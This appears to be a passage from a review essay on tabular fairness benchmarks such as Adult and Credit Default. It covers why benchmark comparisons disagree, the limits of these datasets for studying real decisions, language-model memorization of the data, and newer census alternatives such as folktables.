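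Sex is easy to predict from the other columns in Adult, because the relationship column identifies husbands and wives. It is much harder to predict in Credit Default, where Navya and colleagues reached an AUC of at most 0.65. When the other columns barely predict the group, a model trained without the group column has little basis for treating groups differently, so its gap tends to be small and a fairness method has little to correct. When they predict the group well, the model can treat the groups very differently, and a fairness method can only prevent this by changing how the model uses informative features. Some methods do this better than others, so their results can differ more.

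This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. An importance score shows that a property helped with the prediction, not whether it made a method more or less successful. Many scenarios also share a dataset, so they are not independent. For adversarial debiasing, the shares of yes/no and whole-number columns mattered more than how predictable the group was. Those shares are nearly the same in every scenario from one dataset, so the random forest may have used them to identify the dataset instead of learning a general pattern about column types. The difference in base rates was important for some methods and negligible for others.

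A method's effect can change even when the task and the columns stay the same. Ding and colleagues tested three fairness methods on predicting income from the newer census data, separately for each US state. Learning fair representations reduced the demographic parity difference by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Adjusting a trained model's decisions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by almost five in others.

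### Why the large comparisons disagree

FairGround is one of several attempts to rank fairness methods under common conditions. They hold different things fixed, which explains much of their disagreement.

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2019), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, tested every method on the same prepared data, then varied the preparation and the random splits. Both changes affected the scores, and the researchers concluded that fairness methods were more fragile than previously thought. They also found that many fairness measures rise and fall together. However, enforcing one measure does not always control another. When one method enforced demographic parity on Ding and colleagues' reconstruction of Adult, the equal opportunity difference grew as the income threshold rose.

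*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared only methods that work during training, using a single shared pipeline. A method that penalizes statistical dependence between the model's predictions and the group performed best. *FFB* did not test adjustments to finished models, so it cannot show whether this method beats them.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) argue in *ABCFair* that fairness methods often solve different problems, because some handle only two groups, some aim at one fairness measure and some output probabilities instead of decisions. Their benchmark therefore lets a researcher set these conditions and then compares the methods under them.

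*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2024) reached the most definite conclusion, that no other method the researchers could run gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness than taking the best ordinary model and adjusting its decisions for each group. They based this on thousands of model evaluations on tabular data. Hardt and other colleagues had introduced the adjustment in 2016, so he was testing his own method. The result agrees with a conjecture by Ding, Hardt and colleagues that well-tuned tree models are probably close to the best possible accuracy on the census data, in which case theory implies that the adjustment is optimal.

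FairGround seems to contradict this, because its adjustment after training never came first in three of the four collections above. One possible reason is that FairGround applied the adjustment only to a logistic regression, which can be much weaker than a tree model, and an adjustment cannot recover what the original model failed to learn. When Ding and colleagues predicted long commutes, a constant predictor was right 56.3% of the time, the logistic regression 57.4% and the tree model 65.0%.

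It is also unclear which adjustment FairGround tested. The text names the thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, but the results table has the label "CalibratedEqOdds". In the toolkit that Simson and colleagues used, a similar name belongs to a different method, which also tries to keep probabilities calibrated. If they ran that method, their results don't apply to the one that Cruz and Hardt favor.

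Finally, FairGround's table of winners ranks methods by fairness score alone, while Cruz and Hardt compare accuracy at the same level of fairness. Suppose one method reaches 84% accuracy with a fairness gap of 2 points and another reaches 85% with a gap of 6. Neither result shows which method is better. A researcher would have to let the first method's gap widen to 6 points and then compare the accuracies.

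## What can these datasets say about real decisions, and what has been offered in their place?

Results on these datasets show how a method behaves but little about real decisions, because none of the five outcome columns records a choice that someone made about a person.

Of the five datasets, Adult is the furthest from a real decision. No institution needs to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000, since a lender or landlord who wants to know can ask for a payslip. Simson and colleagues list "contrived prediction tasks" among the known limitations of the most popular fairness benchmarks. The other four are closer to decisions that institutions make, but each lacks something needed to study those decisions.

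| Dataset | Nearest real decision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | A decision to study |
| Law School | Whom to admit | Applicants whom every school rejected |
| Bank Marketing | Whom to phone | Clients' sex and race |
| Credit Default | Whom to give a credit card | People whom the bank refused |
| UTKFace | Whether a customer is old enough | The person's real age |

None of the five records religion or disability, so no result on them can show how a method treats disabled people or religious minorities.

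### Which criticisms of COMPAS carry over?

*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) makes the most detailed case against using such datasets as neutral tests. It covers only COMPAS and similar data on criminal defendants, but several of its points apply more widely.

Their first objection concerns the recorded outcome. Courts want to know whether a released defendant will commit another crime, but the data record only whether police arrested the person again. Police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily than others, so the gap between crimes and arrests varies by race. A model could predict arrests perfectly and still be less accurate about crime for one group. UTKFace has the same weakness, since its labels record how old people look rather than their actual age. Adult has a milder version, because even a correct income figure can reflect unequal pay. The objection hardly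 applies to Bank Marketing, which records exactly what the bank wants to know.

The features can also reflect unfair treatment. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans who considered three past arrests strong evidence about a white man but weak evidence about a Black man, because police there arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things". The credit limit in Credit Default may have a similar problem, because the bank set it. If the bank gave some clients low limits for bad reasons, a model trained on the file would treat those limits as evidence of risk.

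Selection is a third problem. Police cannot rearrest a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail, so the data include outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. Law School and Credit Default have the same gap, but Bank Marketing largely does not.

A fair prediction can still lead to an unfair decision. Judges can ignore a risk score, and Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted chance of re-arrest for people rated "high-risk" ranged from 10% to 42%, depending on the tool. Loan officers could override a model more often for some clients than for others, and Credit Default would not show it.

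Bao and colleagues also blame the way researchers work. Authors sometimes add an experiment on a new dataset within a week to satisfy reviewers, which leaves no time to learn what the columns mean. One member of the team had reviewed several manuscripts that treated "high risk" as the outcome a defendant would prefer, because the file codes it as positive. The same mistake is easy to make with Credit Default. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026), a paper on generating artificial tables, describes the Default and Bank files as "clinical and marketing datasets respectively", although the Default file contains Taiwanese credit card records. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) states that its five benchmarks, including Adult and Credit Default, need no further cleaning and "comprehensively represent real-world scenarios". The first claim is wrong, because Credit Default contains undocumented codes.

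Their main recommendation is that researchers stop using criminal justice data as generic examples, partly because readers may mistake a result for evidence in the political debate over bail and prisons. That risk is much smaller for data on term deposits, so the recommendation does not automatically extend to the other datasets.

### Can a poor stand-in still be a useful test?

Researchers who defend these benchmarks reply that they are studying algorithms, for which a stand-in task is good enough. Ding and colleagues likewise use their own census data to compare methods, not to measure inequality. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms of COMPAS but uses the data only to compare a new method with an older one that had used it, and warns readers that the outcome is unreliable.

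A shared, easily run test can also show that a method fails, even though passing it doesn't prove that the method works. If a paper claims that its method always equalizes true positive rates, one clear failure on Adult refutes the claim, however artificial the task. Such a failure refutes only general claims, since a method that does badly on Adult may still be the best choice elsewhere, as FairGround's results suggest. A test also exposes only problems that its data contain, so a method that breaks down when a group is missing from the training data could pass on all five datasets.

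Bao and colleagues think a well-designed simulation would do this job better, because the researcher knows the truth the data are supposed to reflect. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses both real data and a generator called BiasOnDemand, which can put bias into the outcome alone or into a single feature. But its researchers adjusted the settings until the fairness measures showed strong bias, so the simulation tests how methods handle strong bias of a known kind, not whether real data have it.

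An experiment by Defrance and colleagues, who built the benchmark ABCFair, shows why stand-ins are weakest when the recorded outcome is itself biased. They used records of Portuguese school students that include both the students' real results and people's guesses of those results, collected by an earlier project. They trained models on the guesses, as if these were past decisions by biased people, and scored the models separately against the guesses and the real results.

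Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when scored against the real results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the real results. If Adult's incomes or the bar exam results are biased in a similar way, the usual rankings could put the wrong methods first, and neither file has a second column to check against. However, the evidence comes from one dataset of 856 students, and strangers' guesses may be biased in different ways from an employer's pay decisions.

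### Have language models memorized the test?

A newer worry is that a large language model may reproduce a dataset's answers from its training text instead of predicting them. Researchers now use these models as classifiers by writing out a person's row as text and asking for the outcome. *SMITE* (2025) and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) both test the fairness of such classifiers on Adult, which has been online since 1996 and so may be among the web pages the models were trained on.

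Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, devised four tests for this:

- Show the model the first rows of a file and ask for the next ones.
- Do the same from a random place in the file.
- Hide one highly distinctive value in a random row and ask for it.
- Ask only for the first few characters of the next row.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced the opening rows of Adult, which appear in many online tutorials, but showed no sign of having memorized rows from the middle. They could reproduce random rows from a smaller dataset of Titanic passengers. They showed no sign of having memorized ACS Income, a newer census dataset modeled on Adult.

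Bordt and colleagues then measured how much memorization helped GPT-4. They gave it twenty labeled examples and asked it to classify new people, using four versions of each dataset.

| Version of the data | GPT-4 on Adult | GPT-4 on ACS Income |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 78% |
| A few digits changed | 81% | 78% |
| Columns renamed, numbers rounded | 79% | 77% |
| Names removed, numbers rescaled | 63% | 57% |

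If GPT-4 had been recalling people in Adult, changing digits should have lowered its accuracy, as it did on the Titanic data, where accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. On Adult, the first two changes together lowered accuracy by two points, with a standard error of about one point on each figure. Accuracy fell much more when the names were removed, and it fell just as much on ACS Income, so GPT-4 was probably relying on general knowledge of who earns more. Memory gave it little advantage on Adult, where a logistic regression reached 86%.

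GPT-4 is now old, and larger models tend to memorize more. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) used a more sensitive test. Models had to choose among five ways to fill in an unusual row with a fifth of its columns blanked out, or pick the one real row out of five. The paper called a dataset contaminated if a model beat random guessing. By this standard, Adult was contaminated for all six models in the paper's summary, and the Taiwanese credit data for five.

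Beating random guessing does not prove that a model has memorized a dataset. Adult's education number repeats its education column, and a husband is almost always male, so a model that had never seen the file could rule out some wrong answers. A client's credit card bills in neighboring months are probably similar too. Silvestri and colleagues acknowledge that beating random guessing is the weakest evidence in their scheme, and they do not measure how much contamination raises a model's scores.

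The problem affects private learning with a pretrained language model. If the model was trained on Adult's rows before the private training began, the privacy guarantee covers only the private training. A logistic regression or a neural network trained from scratch on Adult does not have this problem.

Few researchers check for contamination. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found only one paper on such models that explicitly addressed it. Researchers can avoid the problem by pretraining on artificial tables, as *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does, so that every real dataset is new to the model. They can also restrict access to the data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not reproduce rows from a credit dataset that requires registration, although they could produce its column names. But registration removes some of the convenience that made Adult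 popular.

### Newer census data

Ding and colleagues offer the best-known replacement for Adult. Their Python package, folktables, draws on the American Community Survey (ACS), which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year and which the law requires them to answer. It defines five tasks. These are the national figures for 2018:

| Task | What to predict | Rows | Constant predictor | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
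|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance, among people under 65 with low incomes | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago, ages 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Has a job | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

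A researcher can load each task for any of the 50 states or Puerto Rico and any year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task. Researchers can use these to test the objection that the older files come from the wrong time and place.

When Ding and colleagues trained an income model in one US state and tested it in the others, its accuracy and its demographic parity difference between racial groups could rise or fall. A model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in the state where it was trained could violate it elsewhere. Since results carry over so poorly between US states, there is little reason to expect them to carry over between countries, such as from the Taiwanese credit data to the Portuguese bank marketing data.

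Time mattered less. A model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate on 2018 data, but its demographic parity difference hardly changed. Some of the lost accuracy may come from rising wages, which push more people over a fixed $50,000 line. But stability over four years is only weak evidence that results from 1991 or 1994 data still hold.

Newer and larger data did not shrink the gap in true positive rates between white and Black people. For boosted trees, the gap was 11.5 points in the 1994 reconstruction of Adult. In 2018 data with more than 30 times as many people, it was 14.8 points, with rates of 66.5% for white people and 51.7% for Black people. The two years are not strictly comparable, because $50,000 was a less unusual income in 2018.

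Ding and colleagues also compared one national model with separate models for each state. After they adjusted decisions to equalize positive predictions for white and Black people, the national model was 79.2% accurate and the state models 80.2%. The margin was about the same before the adjustment, so the gain came from fitting each state separately, not from losing less accuracy to the adjustment.

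ACSIncome inherits Adult's artificial task. Ding and colleagues kept the $50,000 line so that the new data could replace Adult, although they also provide other cut-offs. In ACSIncome, 37% of people are above the line, compared with 24% in Adult. *Where to Intervene?* moves it to the median, about $38,000, where a constant predictor is right only half the time. The package is larger and better documented than Adult and covers a wider range of places, but nobody has a reason to predict a stranger's income, and the commuting and employment tasks are no closer to a real decision.

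The survey does help with one missing characteristic, disability, which Defrance and colleagues use as a sensitive attribute in three of the five tasks. It doesn't ask about religion, and it covers only the United States.

ACSIncome, the proposed replacement for Adult, is also being used in different versions. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) lists it with 22,268 rows. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses only Californians aged 18 and over, while the original includes 17-year-olds.

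### Looking beyond the United States

Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, searched a catalog of more than 200 fairness datasets. They were looking for an open tabular dataset that was no more than 25 years old, described Europeans, and had an outcome that was good or bad for the person. Only three of the datasets with a suitable task were European. One was too old and another, a Dutch census, required approval to use. That left Student Performance, which covers students at two Portuguese schools and is the source of the records Defrance and colleagues used.

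The student dataset is a poor substitute for Adult. The version that Legast and colleagues tested has only 649 students, so a gap between boys and girls can have a standard error of up to about 4 percentage points. Their ordinary model already treated the sexes almost equally by two of three group measures, which leaves a fairness method little to improve. The gap by age was larger, but students aged 18 or over are usually there because they failed a year, and it is reasonable to consider past failure when predicting exam results.

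The same fairness method had different effects on the three datasets in their experiment. On Adult, it narrowed the gaps between groups. On COMPAS, moderate settings widened the gaps, while strict ones narrowed them but reduced accuracy. On Student Performance, the ordinary model's rates of positive predictions and true positives were already nearly equal between the sexes, and the method never made either more equal.

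Other researchers recommend using more datasets instead of a better one. *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* (2023) suggests that papers use at least 20. FairGround includes a collection with at most one dataset per country, but that collection has only ten datasets, and nearly 60% of the full corpus comes from the United States.

Records of actual decisions do exist. For example, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires US mortgage lenders to report whether they approved each application, along with the applicant's race and sex. These records have the opposite gap from Credit Default, because they contain the lender's decision but not whether the borrower later repaid. A researcher can therefore compare approval rates but cannot calculate equal opportunity as Hardt and colleagues defined it for loans.

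### Have researchers switched?

Some papers have switched to newer datasets. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* uses the ACS tasks as its main test and includes Adult and COMPAS among its additional tests, while *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* takes most of its tasks from folktables. Many papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely on the older datasets.

Other papers use the new data alongside the old. *Where to Intervene?* uses ACSIncome with Adult and COMPAS. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses ACSIncome with Adult, Bank Marketing and Credit Default. It forms groups in Bank Marketing partly by the length of the last call, which the bank knows only once it has the client's answer.

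A third set of papers uses no ACS data. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests its theory on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing, and *SMITE*, *FairDiffuseVQVAE* and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* also use older benchmarks. These papers are examples, not a representative sample, so they cannot show what share of the field has moved away from older benchmarks.

Papers also still use different versions of Adult. *SMITE* reports 44,869 rows after cleaning and *Where to Intervene?* reports 47,621. Neither count matches the full file, the usual cleaned version or the training set.

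Bao and colleagues explain that researchers keep repeating earlier experiments because leaving out a standard dataset risks rejection for failing to compare with previous work. Existing software also makes the standard datasets easier to reuse. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* takes its four datasets from the AIF360 software package for reproducibility. Using a common copy of Adult does help with that, but it isn't a reason to choose Adult over another dataset.
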